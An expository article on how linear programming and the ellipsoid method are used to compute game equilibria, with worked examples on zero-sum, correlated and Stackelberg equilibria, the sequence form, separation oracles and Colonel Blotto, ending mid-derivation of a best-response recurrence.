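# The ellipsoid method in computing game equilibria and why it is slow in practice

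## Games, equilibria and linear programs

The ellipsoid method is an algorithm for linear programming, the problem of maximizing a linear function subject to linear inequalities. An equilibrium of a game is, roughly, a way of playing that leaves no player a reason to change. Several kinds of equilibrium are solutions of linear programs, which can be far larger than the games themselves. Computer scientists use the ellipsoid method to prove that a computer can find equilibria without an astronomical amount of work, even in games with more strategies than any machine could list. People who write solvers for large games rarely run it, because it is slow in practice.

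### Zero-sum games

A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs that depend on what everyone chooses. A pure strategy is a single choice from that set. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and a player who uses one cares about their expected payoff. A zero-sum game is a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single table describes it. Each number in the table below is what the column player pays the row player.

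| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1 | 2 |

A row player who always plays Top risks getting 0, and one who always plays Bottom risks getting 1. Mixing does better. Suppose the row player plays Top with probability t and Bottom with probability b. The expected payoff is 3t + b if the column player answers with Left, and 2b if the answer is Right. The row player wants the largest amount v that holds up against both answers, which is a linear program:

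- maximize v
- subject to 3t + b ≥ v and 2b ≥ v
- with t + b = 1, and t and b not negative.

Substituting b = 1 − t turns the two inequalities into v ≤ 1 + 2t and v ≤ 2 − 2t. The first bound rises with t and the second falls, so v is largest where they meet, at t = 1/4 and v = 3/2. The column player solves a corresponding linear program that minimizes the largest expected payment. Its solution is to play Left half the time, which keeps the expected payment at 3/2 whatever the row player does.

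In a two-player zero-sum game, the highest average payoff the row player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the column player can hold the row player. John von Neumann proved this in his minimax theorem of 1928. The common number is the value of the game. A pair of strategies that guarantee it is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning independent strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. The row player's linear program has one variable per row, plus v for the guaranteed payoff, and one inequality per column. These inequalities are enough because a mixed strategy for the column player only averages the payoffs of the individual columns.

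Linear programs can also be turned into zero-sum games. George Dantzig showed how in 1951, but noted one case in which his conversion fails. Adler (2012), in *The equivalence of linear programs and zero-sum games*, resolved that case. A fast exact method for all zero-sum games would therefore give one for all linear programs.

### Correlated equilibrium

The linear program above no longer works outside zero-sum games, because each player's expected payoff multiplies that player's probabilities by everybody else's, and products of unknowns are not linear. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden note in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would therefore give one for every problem in PPAD, a large class of problems that always have a solution but may be hard to solve.

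In 1974 Robert Aumann proposed the correlated equilibrium, which restores linearity. It is a probability distribution over joint actions. A mediator draws one joint action from it and privately tells each player only that player's own part. No player gains by disobeying if the others obey. The unknowns are now the probabilities of joint actions, and the equilibrium conditions never multiply them together.

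Papadimitriou and Roughgarden illustrate this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards the same intersection. The first number in each cell is the payoff of driver 1, who picks the row.

| | Stop | Go |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Go** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Let the mediator choose "both stop" with probability a, "1 stops, 2 goes" with probability b, "1 goes, 2 stops" with probability c, and "both go" with probability d. When driver 1 hears "stop", driver 2 has heard "stop" or "go" with probabilities proportional to a and b. Obeying is worth 4a + b and going is worth 5a, so obeying is a best response when 4a + b ≥ 5a, or b ≥ a. When driver 1 hears "go", obeying is worth 5c and stopping is worth 4c + d, which gives c ≥ d. The same reasoning for driver 2 gives c ≥ a and b ≥ d. Every distribution that meets these four inequalities is a correlated equilibrium.

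The values a = b = c = 1/3 and d = 0 satisfy all four inequalities. A driver told to stop has a 50–50 chance that the other was also told to stop, and expects 2.5 from either action. A driver told to go knows that the other was told to stop, and so gets 5 by going and 4 by stopping. Each driver expects 10/3 overall. If a fair coin decides which one of them goes, in effect a traffic light, each expects 3. In the Nash equilibrium where both choose at random with equal odds, each expects only 2.5.

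No correlated equilibrium of this game has a higher total payoff than the one-third distribution. The sum of the two payoffs is 8a + 6b + 6c, which equals 6 + 2a − 6d because the probabilities add up to one. Since a cannot be larger than b or c, it is at most 1/3. Maximizing a total like this over the correlated equilibria is again a linear program.

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' recommendations are independent. Since every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, it also has a correlated equilibrium. With n players who have m strategies each, the linear program needs one inequality for each player and each ordered pair of two different strategies of that player, n·m·(m − 1) in all, and one variable for each of the mⁿ combinations of strategies.

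### Commitment and Stackelberg equilibrium

In some games, the players do not move simultaneously. A security service that patrols the same sites every day in effect announces its patrol probabilities, because an attacker can watch for a month before choosing a target. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the best mixed strategy a leader can commit to when a follower observes the probabilities, but not the outcome of the day's draw, and responds optimally.

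Suppose one guard can protect either a bank or a shop, and an attacker will hit one of them. The first number in each cell is the guard's payoff.

| | Guard is there | Guard is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack on the bank** | 1, −1 | −5, 3 |
| **Attack on the shop** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

Let p be the probability that the guard protects the bank. The attacker expects 3 − 4p from the bank and 2p − 1 from the shop, and so prefers the bank when p is below 2/3 and the shop when p is above 2/3. The guard expects 6p − 5 from an attack on the bank and 1 − 2p from an attack on the shop.

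The standard way to solve such a game, which Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2006, is to settle the follower's response in advance and solve one linear program for each possible response. Each program maximizes the leader's payoff subject to the condition that the chosen response really is the follower's best. Here there are two:

- For an attack on the bank, maximize 6p − 5 subject to p ≤ 2/3. The optimum is p = 2/3, where the guard gets −1.
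- For an attack on the shop, maximize 1 − 2p subject to p ≥ 2/3. The optimum is again p = 2/3, and the guard gets −1/3.

The guard keeps the better result, −1/3. At exactly p = 2/3 the attacker is indifferent, and the usual convention is to break the tie in the leader's favor. The convention matters little, because if the guard protects the bank with probability 0.67, the attacker strictly prefers the shop and the guard's payoff falls by less than 0.01.

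If the two sides chose simultaneously, the only Nash equilibrium would have the same p, but the attacker would hit the bank a quarter of the time and the guard would have an expected payoff of −1/2. The guard gains the difference between this payoff and the earlier one by being able to commit. Commitment gives no advantage in a zero-sum game, since a minimax player already assumes that the opponent will respond perfectly.

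Conitzer and Korzhyk's *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* merges the separate programs into one, whose solution is the best correlated strategy for the leader to commit to. This program resembles the one for correlated equilibrium, but without the leader's obedience conditions. Every correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game is therefore still available to the leader, so the leader can never do worse by committing.

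### Exact and approximate solutions

Computer scientists measure an algorithm's running time against the length of its input in bits. For a game written as a table, this length is the number of payoffs times the number of digits needed to write each one. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is bounded by some fixed power of the input length. Game theorists also care whether equilibria can be computed in polynomial time, because an equilibrium that nobody can compute is a poor prediction of how people behave. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden quote the computer scientist Kamal Jain, who argued that a market cannot find an equilibrium that a PC cannot find.

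Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time. His bound depends on the number of inequalities n, the number of variables d and the number of bits L in the data, so the bound allows more steps when payoffs have more digits (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of arithmetic operations depends only on n and d. Whether linear programming had such an algorithm was a famous open question until OpenAI published one in November 2026. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists it with another result from that month, a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, in which both players see the whole state and chance helps to decide what follows. The running time still grows with n and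 d under either kind of bound, so neither helps when n or d is extremely large.

An ε-equilibrium is a strategy profile or distribution from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, so an exact equilibrium is the case ε = 0. If the row player in the first table chooses Top with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25, the column player's best response becomes Right, which lowers the payment from 1.50 to 1.48. A strategy's exploitability is the amount a best-responding opponent gains beyond the value of the game, which here is 0.02. Together with the column player's optimal strategy, the row player's strategy forms a 0.02-equilibrium.

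Papadimitriou and Roughgarden compare their method, which is based on the ellipsoid method, with learning procedures in which players repeat the game and adjust. Their method takes time polynomial in log(1/ε), while the learning procedures need a number of rounds proportional to a fixed power of 1/ε. When ε is one millionth, log₂(1/ε) is about 20, while (1/ε)² is a trillion. This gives the ellipsoid method a large advantage when the answer must have many correct digits. The advantage matters much less when the payoffs are themselves estimates, as the guard's −5 would be, and an error of one percent is harmless.

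### Programs that outgrow the game

The linear programs so far had few variables because the games had few strategies. Many games of practical interest have short descriptions but enormous strategy sets.

Games about allocating resources can have short descriptions but very large strategy sets. If ten identical guards can cover ten of a hundred targets, a few hundred payoffs describe the game, but the guards can be placed in about 17 trillion ways. Each placement is a pure strategy, and the linear program for the leader's mixed strategy has a variable for each one. In Colonel Blotto, a game in which two commanders divide their troops among battlefields, both sides have strategy sets of this kind.

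Adding players has a similar effect. Thirty drivers who can each stop or go have 2³⁰ possible combinations of choices, more than a billion, and a full table needs thirty payoffs for each. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden remark that computing a correlated equilibrium from such a table is easy only for the wrong reason, because the input is already exponentially long. They instead study succinct games, which have shorter descriptions. In a symmetric game, a player's payoff depends on their own choice and on how many others choose each action, so sixty numbers describe the thirty-driver case. In a polymatrix game, every player plays a separate two-person game against each of the others and adds up the payoffs, which takes 3,480 numbers for thirty players with two actions each.

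A shorter description of the game does not shrink the linear program. With thirty drivers, the program has only sixty obedience inequalities but more than a billion variables. Every linear program has a dual, in which each inequality becomes a variable and each variable becomes an inequality. The dual of the thirty-driver program therefore has few variables and more than a billion inequalities. The ellipsoid method is of theoretical interest for programs of this shape.

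### The sequence form

Games that unfold over time also have huge strategy sets, but zero-sum games of this kind have an equivalent small linear program. In one card game, for example, a player holds one of thirteen ranks and either bets or checks. If the player checks, the opponent may bet, and the player must then call or fold. An information set is a group of positions that the player cannot tell apart, here because the opponent's card is hidden. The player has two information sets per rank, 26 in all. A pure strategy fixes a choice at each one in advance, so there are 2²⁶ pure strategies, about 67 million.

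Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel avoided this blow-up in the 1990s by using realization weights as the variables. *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) briefly explains the idea. The realization weight of a sequence of a player's own actions is the product of the probabilities with which the player takes them. Suppose a player holding a nine checks with probability 3/4 and, facing a bet, calls with probability 1/3. The weight of "check" is 3/4, that of "check, then call" is 1/4, and that of "check, then fold" is 1/2. The last two weights add up to the first, and dividing 1/4 by 3/4 recovers the probability of calling.

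Each information set contributes one such equation. In the card game, 52 weights and 26 equations replace 67 million probabilities. Miltersen and Sørensen write the equations as Ex = e for one player's weights x and Fy = f for the other player's weights y, where all weights are nonnegative. The probability of reaching any final position is the product of one weight from x, one weight from y and the probability of the deal, so the expected payoff is xᵀAy, where the matrix A is built directly from the game tree.

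For a fixed x, the opponent solves a linear program: minimize xᵀAy subject to Fy = f and y ≥ 0. By duality, this has the same optimal value as a maximization over new variables q, one for each equation in Fy = f. Maximizing over x and q together gives the full program: maximize fᵀq subject to Fᵀq ≤ Aᵀx, Ex = e and x ≥ 0. Its size is roughly the number of information sets. By 2005, poker researchers had used it on games with millions of information sets, which are too large to write out as a table of pure strategies.

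The construction depends on perfect recall, the condition that players never forget what they have done or learned. It also leaves behavior unspecified after moves that a player never makes. If a player never checks with an ace, the weight of "check" is zero, and the probability of calling afterwards is zero divided by zero. Koller and Avi Pfeffer, who implemented the method in the 1990s, noticed that the resulting strategies could look odd. A player sure of winning $1 against a perfect opponent might still play for $1 after the opponent made a mistake that put $10,000 within reach. The strategy still guarantees the value of the game, which is all the linear program requires. Miltersen and Sørensen address this by giving every sequence a tiny minimum weight and computing the limit as that minimum shrinks to zero, which also takes only polynomial time for zero-sum games.

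Optimal commitments are harder to compute in game trees. Joshua Letchford and Conitzer proved in 2010 that finding a Stackelberg equilibrium is NP-hard when a tree contains both hidden information and chance moves. Unless P = NP, the problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, and no linear program that solves it can be constructed in polynomial time.

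## How the ellipsoid method works and what its proof guarantees

The ellipsoid method searches for a point that satisfies a set of inequalities. It starts with a ball large enough to contain a solution if there is one, and repeatedly replaces it with an ellipsoid of smaller volume that still contains every solution in the ball. The search ends when the center of the ellipsoid is a solution, or when the ellipsoid has become too small to hold the solutions, which proves there are none. A small extension of the method finds the best solution.

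### Origins and reception

The method comes from convex optimization, the problem of minimizing a bowl-shaped function over a region without dents. Linear programming is a special case. In 1965 Levin and Newman independently proposed repeatedly cutting such a region through its center of gravity. Each cut leaves at most 63% of the volume, but computing the center of gravity of a many-sided region is close to impossible in high dimensions. In 1976 David Yudin and Arkadi Nemirovski instead enclosed the region in an ellipsoid, whose center a computer can track with simple formulas. With n variables, their method may need n times as many cuts, but each cut is practical to compute. Their method turned out to be a special case of an algorithm that Naum Shor had published in 1970, and Shor gave the first fully explicit description of the ellipsoid method in 1977, according to the survey by Bland,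 Goldfarb and Todd (1981), *The Ellipsoid Method*.

None of these mathematicians was working on linear programming. The standard tool there was George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947, which moves from corner to corner of the feasible region. It is fast on most practical problems, but in the 1970s Victor Klee and George Minty constructed linear programs on which Dantzig's rule for choosing the next corner takes exponentially many steps. Nobody knew whether any algorithm could solve every linear program in polynomial time until Leonid Khachiyan showed in a four-page note in February 1979 that the ellipsoid method could. Until then, the method had assumed exact real numbers and an estimate of the distance to a solution. As Todd (2005) explains in *Leonid Khachiyan, 1952–2005*, Khachiyan's contribution was to bound the size of solutions, the volume of feasible regions and the precision of the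 arithmetic.

The note contained no proofs, and few people in the West saw it at first. Anand Subramanian tells the story in INFORMS's *Revisiting “The Great Mathematical Sputnik of 1979”* (2026). Eugene Lawler of Berkeley came across a blurry photocopy at a German conference in May 1979, helped translate it and mailed it to about a dozen colleagues. Péter Gács and László Lovász worked out the proofs in a couple of days in July and presented them in Montreal in August. Khachiyan's own proofs appeared in *Polynomial algorithms in linear programming* (1980).

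Newspapers took Khachiyan's result for a practical breakthrough. On October 29, 1979, the Guardian implied that he had solved the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities and is NP-hard. The New York Times put the discovery on its front page on November 7 and suggested that it might affect secret codes. Dantzig told the Times that virtually every department of the US government had called to ask what it meant. Some specialists also expected a faster tool. *Linear Programming is a Shrinking Watermelon and Optimality is a Black Hole*, a 1980 journal article, predicted that the new method "will almost certainly beat simplex for some LP problems". By 1981 Bland and colleagues reported a general consensus that the method was not a practical alternative, and Todd later wrote that many people had tried and failed to make it one.

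### One iteration

The n unknowns form a point x, and every constraint has the form aᵀx ≤ β, where a is a vector of coefficients and β is a number. The method describes an ellipsoid by its center c and an n-by-n matrix B. The ellipsoid consists of all points x with (x − c)ᵀB⁻¹(x − c) ≤ 1. The lengths of its semi-axes are the square roots of B's eigenvalues, so for a ball of radius R, B is R² times the identity.

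Each iteration has three steps:

1. Test the center. If c satisfies every constraint, stop and return it.
2. Obtain a cut. Otherwise, pick a constraint aᵀx ≤ β that c violates. Every solution has aᵀx ≤ β < aᵀc, so all the solutions lie in the half of the ellipsoid where aᵀx ≤ aᵀc.
3. Replace the ellipsoid with the smallest ellipsoid that contains this half.

The third step lets back in some points that the cut had excluded. In return, the description of the search region never grows beyond one center and one matrix, however many cuts the method has made. Two formulas give the new center and the new matrix:

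- c′ = c − (1/(n + 1)) · Ba / √(aᵀBa)
- B′ = (n²/(n² − 1)) · (B − (2/(n + 1)) · (Ba)(Ba)ᵀ / (aᵀBa))

Bland and colleagues call the three constants the step, 1/(n + 1), the dilation, 2/(n + 1), and the expansion, n²/(n² − 1). The step moves the center into the half that remains. The dilation flattens the ellipsoid in the direction of the cut, and the expansion then enlarges it slightly in all directions so that it still covers the rim of the half-ellipsoid. If the old ellipsoid was a ball, the update shrinks it by a factor of n/(n + 1) along a and stretches it by a factor of n/√(n² − 1) in every direction at right angles to a.

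For example, the triangle defined by x ≤ −1/4, y ≤ −1/4 and x + y ≥ −1 lies inside the unit disc. With this disc as the starting ellipse, n = 2 and B is the identity matrix. The disc's center, (0, 0), violates x ≤ −1/4, so a = (1, 0). The step moves the center to (−1/3, 0). The entry of B for the x-direction becomes 4/3 · (1 − 2/3) = 4/9, and the entry for the y-direction becomes 4/3. The new ellipse therefore has semi-axes of 2/3 and about 1.155, and its area is 2/3 × 1.155, or about 77%, of the disc's area.

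The ellipse contains the left half of the disc because every point (x, y) on the unit circle satisfies (x + 1/3)²/(4/9) + y²/(4/3) = 1 + (3/2)·x·(x + 1), and the right side is at most 1 for every x between −1 and 0. The ellipse touches the circle at (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and extends past the cut to x = 1/3.

The new center satisfies x ≤ −1/4 but violates y ≤ −1/4, so the next cut is horizontal. The same formulas move the center to about (−0.333, −0.385) and turn the ellipse back into a circle with radius 0.77 and 59% of the original area. This center satisfies all three constraints, so the method stops after two cuts.

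Both cuts removed less than they could have, because the method shifted each violated constraint until it passed through the center. A deep cut uses the constraint without shifting it. For the first cut above, the smallest ellipse containing the part of the disc with x ≤ −1/4 has center (−1/2, 0), semi-axes 0.5 and about 1.118, and 56% of the disc's area. Deep cuts speed up examples like this one, but Rebennack (2007), in *Ellipsoid Method*, notes that neither they nor the other known refinements reduce the worst-case running time significantly.

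### The bound on the number of iterations

In n dimensions, a cut through a ball shrinks one axis and stretches the other n − 1, so it multiplies the volume by

n/(n + 1) · (n²/(n² − 1))^((n−1)/2).

The inequality 1 + z ≤ e^z, which holds for every number z, gives a simpler bound on this product. Since n/(n + 1) equals 1 − 1/(n + 1), it is at most e^(−1/(n+1)). Since n²/(n² − 1) equals 1 + 1/(n² − 1), raising it to the power (n − 1)/2 gives at most e^(1/(2(n+1))). Multiplying the two bounds shows that each cut reduces the volume to at most e^(−1/(2(n+1))) times its previous value. The same holds for any ellipsoid, because a change of coordinates turns it into a ball and multiplies all volumes by the same number.

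In two dimensions the bound is e^(−1/6), or about 0.85, which is weaker than the true ratio of 0.77. With a hundred variables, each cut reduces the volume by only about 0.5%.

Now suppose that the feasible set lies inside a ball of radius R, where the method starts, and that it contains some ball of radius r, whose location nobody needs to know. The volume of a ball in n dimensions is proportional to the n-th power of its radius. After k cuts, the ellipsoid has at most e^(−k/(2(n+1))) times the volume of the large ball. It still contains the whole feasible set, including the small ball, whose volume is (r/R)ⁿ times that of the large one. The two statements are compatible only if k/(2(n + 1)) ≤ n · ln(R/r). The method therefore finds a feasible point after at most

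2n(n + 1) · ln(R/r)

cuts. If it has found none by then, no feasible set with an inner ball of radius r exists. For the triangle, R = 1 and r is about 0.146, so the guarantee is 23 cuts, although two were enough.

The bound depends on the radii only through a logarithm, so halving r adds 2n(n + 1) · ln 2 cuts, about eight in the plane, however small r already is. The center-of-gravity method has a similar guarantee, but its centers are too hard to compute. The relaxation method takes little computation per step but has no such guarantee. Agmon, and independently Motzkin and Schoenberg, published versions of it in 1954. It also moves a point towards violated constraints, and can be pictured as shrinking a ball around the solutions. The rate at which the ball shrinks depends on the numbers in the problem, and later work found cases that take exponentially many steps. The ellipsoid method avoids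 this by changing the shape of the search region, which makes the rate depend on n alone.

### Where the two radii come from

A proof that linear programming can be solved in polynomial time cannot assume that R and r are given. For problems with integer coefficients, Khachiyan derived them from L, the number of symbols needed to write down the input. If a system of inequalities has a solution, it has one that can be found by treating some of the inequalities as equations. The coordinates of that solution are ratios of determinants of input numbers, and an integer matrix that takes few symbols to write has a determinant of limited size. Khachiyan concluded that a system with a solution has one within 2^L of the origin, so R = 2^L is large enough.

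The inner radius is more troublesome, because a feasible set may contain no ball. For example, the probabilities of Top and Bottom in a mixed strategy must add up to one, so the possible pairs form a line segment in the plane, which has no area. The ellipsoids can close in on such a set indefinitely without their centers landing on it. Bland and colleagues constructed a problem that has solutions, but on which the unmodified method converges to a point that is not a solution.

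Khachiyan's remedy is to loosen every constraint aᵀx ≤ β to aᵀx ≤ β + 2^(−L). The vector a has length at most 2^L, so moving a solution x of the original system by at most 2^(−2L) changes aᵀx by at most 2^L · 2^(−2L) = 2^(−L), and the moved point still satisfies the loosened constraints. The loosened feasible set therefore contains a ball of radius r = 2^(−2L) around every original solution. Khachiyan also proved that loosening the constraints this little never makes an unsolvable system solvable. From a solution of the loosened system, a computer can construct a solution of the original one in polynomial time.

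With these values, R/r is 2^(3L), and the iteration bound is less than 6n(n + 1)L. Each iteration takes a polynomial amount of arithmetic on numbers with polynomially many digits, so the whole computation takes polynomial time. The triangle takes 28 symbols in the encoding that Bland and colleagues use. Using only the constraints, the method would start from a disc with a radius of 2²⁸, about 268 million, and might need up to 1,008 cuts. Bland and colleagues recommend using whatever bounds on the solution are known in advance.

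The method needs some information about r if it can learn about the feasible set only by asking about individual points. Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver (1981) proved this in *The Ellipsoid Method and Its Consequences in Combinatorial Optimization* with an imagined adversary. The feasible set is a thin needle of length 1 that starts at the origin and points somewhere between right and up, and the task is to maximize x + y over it. Whenever the algorithm asks about a point inside the needle, the adversary swaps the needle for a thinner one that misses the point and is consistent with all earlier answers. The answers are also consistent with a needle half as long, over which the maximum of x + y is lower by at least about 1/2, so the algorithm cannot tell the two needles apart however many questions it asks. A known lower bound on r would stop the adversary by limiting how thin the needle could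 become.

### From feasible points to exact optima

To find the best feasible point of a linear program, Gács and Lovász combined the program with its dual and required the dual objective to be no larger than the primal one. Only optimal solutions meet this requirement, so it was enough to find any feasible point of the combined system. The drawbacks are that this system has more variables and its feasible set is always flat.

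The other common approach keeps the original variables. When the center violates a constraint, the method cuts as before. When the center is feasible, the method records it if it is the best so far and cuts away the half of the ellipsoid where the objective is lower. The same volume argument shows that the best recorded center approaches the optimum, and the number of iterations grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

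An approximate solution can be rounded to an exact one. Let Δ be the largest determinant, ignoring signs, of any square block of the constraint coefficients. The coordinates of every corner of the feasible region are fractions with denominators of at most Δ. Two different such fractions differ by at least 1/Δ², so at most one lies within 1/(2Δ²) of any given number. The zero-sum game with Top and Bottom gave the constraints v − 2t ≤ 1 and v + 2t ≤ 2, for which Δ is 4. An approximate solution with t = 0.26 identifies t = 1/4, because no other fraction with a denominator up to 4 is within 1/32 of 0.26. If several corners are tied for the optimum, an approximate solution may lie between them. Grötschel and colleagues therefore first add a different tiny amount to each variable's coefficient in the objective, so that only one corner is optimal.

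### Why the number of constraints does not matter

The bound 2n(n + 1) · ln(R/r) depends on the number of variables and the two radii, but not on the number of constraints. Each iteration uses one violated constraint, and the formulas for c′ and B′ need only its coefficient vector a. The method can find that constraint by searching a list or by using any other separation oracle, which is a procedure that, given a point, either confirms that the point satisfies every constraint or returns a violated one.

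Bland and colleagues illustrate this with the design of a communication network. A planner chooses a capacity for the link between every two of N nodes, so that each pair of nodes can exchange a required amount of traffic at the lowest total cost. A network meets the requirements if, for every way of splitting the nodes into two groups, the links between the groups together have enough capacity for the pair with the largest requirement among those the split separates. With 30 nodes there are 435 variables and 2²⁹ − 1 such constraints, about 537 million.

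The separation oracle checks a proposed set of capacities without listing all the constraints. It computes the maximum flow between two nodes, which is the most traffic that can pass between them when the rest of the network is idle. If the flow falls short of the requirement, the algorithm also finds the bottleneck, a split of the nodes whose connecting links have too little total capacity, and this split is a violated constraint. If the flows are large enough for all pairs, the capacities are feasible. Ralph Gomory and T. C. Hu had shown that checking N − 1 well-chosen pairs is enough, so for 30 nodes, 29 flow computations replace 537 million comparisons.

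This network problem also has a compact (polynomial-size) equivalent linear program, which describes the flow between every pair of nodes explicitly. For 30 nodes, it has about 190,000 variables. The ellipsoid method has a much lower iteration bound on the program with 537 million constraints, because that program has only 435 variables.

The radii 2^L and 2^(−2L) depend on the length of the input, which is exponential when exponentially many constraints are written out. The method therefore needs radii from another source. For the network, the feasible region contains a ball of radius 1 around any design that gives every link one unit more than its own pair of nodes requires. Grötschel and colleagues give a general rule for polytopes (bounded regions with flat sides) that have an interior. If the coordinates of every corner and of one known interior point have numerators and denominators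 no larger than T, then R = 2nT and r = (2T)^(−n²−n) are valid radii. The logarithm of R/r is then polynomial in n and in the number of digits of T, however many sides the polytope has.

### Separation and optimization are equivalent

The ellipsoid method turns a polynomial-time separation oracle into a polynomial-time algorithm for maximizing linear functions. Grötschel and colleagues proved the converse, so for any class of convex sets with known R and r, one exists if and only if the other does. In general, both problems can be solved only to within a small error ε, since an optimal point may have irrational coordinates, but for polytopes whose corners have rational coordinates, both can be solved exactly.

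The proof of the converse uses the polar of a convex set. If K contains the origin in its interior, its polar K* is the set of all vectors u such that uᵀx ≤ 1 for every x in K, so each point of K gives a constraint on K*. For example, the polar of the square with corners (±1, ±1) is the diamond |u₁| + |u₂| ≤ 1. An algorithm can test whether u = (0.8, 0.5) is in the diamond by maximizing 0.8x + 0.5y over the square. The maximum is 1.3, at the corner (1, 1). This exceeds 1, so u lies outside the diamond, and the corner gives the violated constraint u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1. An algorithm that optimizes over K is thus a separation oracle for K*.

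With that oracle, the ellipsoid method can optimize over K*. The polar of K* is K, so the same argument with K and K* exchanged turns optimization over K* into a separation oracle for K. In games, a best-response oracle returns an optimal pure strategy against a given mixed strategy, which makes it the kind of optimization algorithm this theorem requires.

The equivalence also carries hardness from one problem to the other. One can write the traveling salesman problem as a linear program with an enormous number of constraints, but this does not justify the headlines of 1979. A polynomial-time separation oracle for that program would solve the traveling salesman problem in polynomial time, so finding one is no easier than the original problem. Grötschel and colleagues used the theorem both to find algorithms and to prove hardness. Their results included the first polynomial-time algorithm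 for minimizing submodular functions, which are set functions with diminishing returns, and a proof that a certain graph-coloring problem is NP-hard. They wrote that their algorithms seemed much less efficient than existing special-purpose ones. Their aim was to prove many problems solvable in polynomial time at once, and to indicate where a search for practical algorithms might succeed.

### Writing a point as a mixture of corners

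Sometimes an optimal point is not directly usable. Suppose that two guards protect two of three sites each day, and that the best plan covers the sites with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. These numbers are marginals, the probabilities that a mixed strategy gives to each component of a pure strategy. To follow them, the guards need a lottery over actual assignments. The possible assignments are the corners (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) of a polytope, and the lottery's probabilities are weights that make the average of these corners equal to (0.9, 0.6, 0.5).

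Grötschel and colleagues proved that, for polytopes over which one can optimize in polynomial time, a computer can find such an average in polynomial time using at most n + 1 corners. The construction starts at any corner, say (1, 1, 0), and draws a line through the target point until it leaves the polytope, here at (0.8, 0.2, 1). The target lies halfway between the two, so (1, 1, 0) gets a weight of 1/2. The exit point lies on the side of the polytope where the third site is always covered. The next line starts from a corner on that side, (1, 0, 1), runs through (0.8, 0.2, 1) and ends at the corner (0, 1, 1). Since (0.8, 0.2, 1) is 0.8 times (1, 0, 1) plus 0.2 times (0, 1, 1), the three assignments get probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

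Each line ends on a face with one dimension less than the last, so the construction reaches a corner after at most n lines. The computer doesn't need a list of sides or corners. Given a point just past the line's exit, a separation oracle returns the side that the line crossed. To find a corner on all the sides crossed so far, the computer adds their coefficient vectors and maximizes the linear function with the resulting coefficients.

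Grötschel and colleagues showed a similar result for the dual of a linear program with n variables and exponentially many constraints. Under the same conditions, a computer can find in polynomial time an optimal dual solution in which at most n of the exponentially many variables are nonzero.

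## Theorems for zero-sum and Stackelberg games with exponentially many strategies

The ellipsoid method copes with exponentially many constraints but not with exponentially many variables, and the linear program for a large zero-sum game can have both. In many such games, however, the payoffs depend only on the marginals of each mixed strategy. For these games, computer scientists use a common recipe to prove that a computer can find an equilibrium in polynomial time:

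1. Describe every mixed strategy by its marginals, so that the payoff is linear in each player's marginals.
2. Write a linear program whose variables are one player's marginals. They must lie in the polytope of achievable marginals, meaning those that some mixed strategy produces.
3. Run the ellipsoid method on this program, with a best-response oracle to find violated constraints.
4. Write the optimal marginals as a lottery over a few pure strategies.

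Each new game calls for only one new algorithm, the best-response oracle. The 1981 theorems of Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver supply the rest.

### Colonel Blotto

In Colonel Blotto, which Émile Borel introduced in 1921, two commanders divide their troops among battlefields, and the payoff on each battlefield depends on how many troops each of them sent there. *From Duels to Battlefields* (Ahmadinejad, Dehghani and colleagues, 2016) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for the version with indivisible troops. The algorithm allows armies of different sizes and any payoff function of the two troop counts on a battlefield.

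A commander with 30 troops and 20 battlefields has 49!/(30!·19!) pure strategies, or about 1.9 × 10¹³. A payoff table for two such commanders would have about 3.6 × 10²⁶ entries. The marginals are the probabilities x(i, j) that the commander sends j troops to battlefield i. There are only 20 × 31 = 620 of them, since j ranges from 0 to 30.

The marginals determine the expected payoffs because the total payoff is a sum over battlefields. If the two sides' marginals are x(i, j) and y(i, l), and battlefield i pays u(i, j, l) when they send j and l troops, the expected payoff is the sum of x(i, j) · y(i, l) · u(i, j, l) over all i, j and l. For example, suppose each side has three troops to divide among three battlefields, each paying 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. A commander could choose with equal probability among the allocations (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1), or among all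 six orderings of 0, 1 and 2. Either way, each battlefield gets 0, 1 or 2 troops with probability 1/3 each, so the expected payoff against any opponent is the same.

Some sets of marginals match no mixed strategy. A commander with three troops and two battlefields cannot send 1 or 2 troops to one battlefield with equal odds and 0 or 3 troops to the other with equal odds. The average total would be three, but no combination of these numbers adds up to three. The linear program therefore has two kinds of constraints:

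- maximize U
- subject to x being achievable (the membership constraints)
- and x earning at least U against every pure strategy of the opponent (the payoff constraints).

For two armies of 30 troops, this program has 621 variables and 1.9 × 10¹³ payoff constraints. The polytope of achievable marginals also has exponentially many sides.

### Finding a violated constraint

To check the payoff constraints for a proposed x and U, the algorithm first computes c(i, t), the commander's expected payoff on battlefield i if the opponent sends t troops there. It then finds the opponent's best response, the allocation that makes the sum of these numbers smallest. Let d(i, t) be the smallest possible sum over battlefields 1 to i when the opponent uses exactly t troops on them. The opponent sends some number s of these troops to battlefield i and the rest to the earlier ones, so

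d(i, t) = the minimum, over s from 0 to t, of d(i − 1, t − s) + c(i, s).

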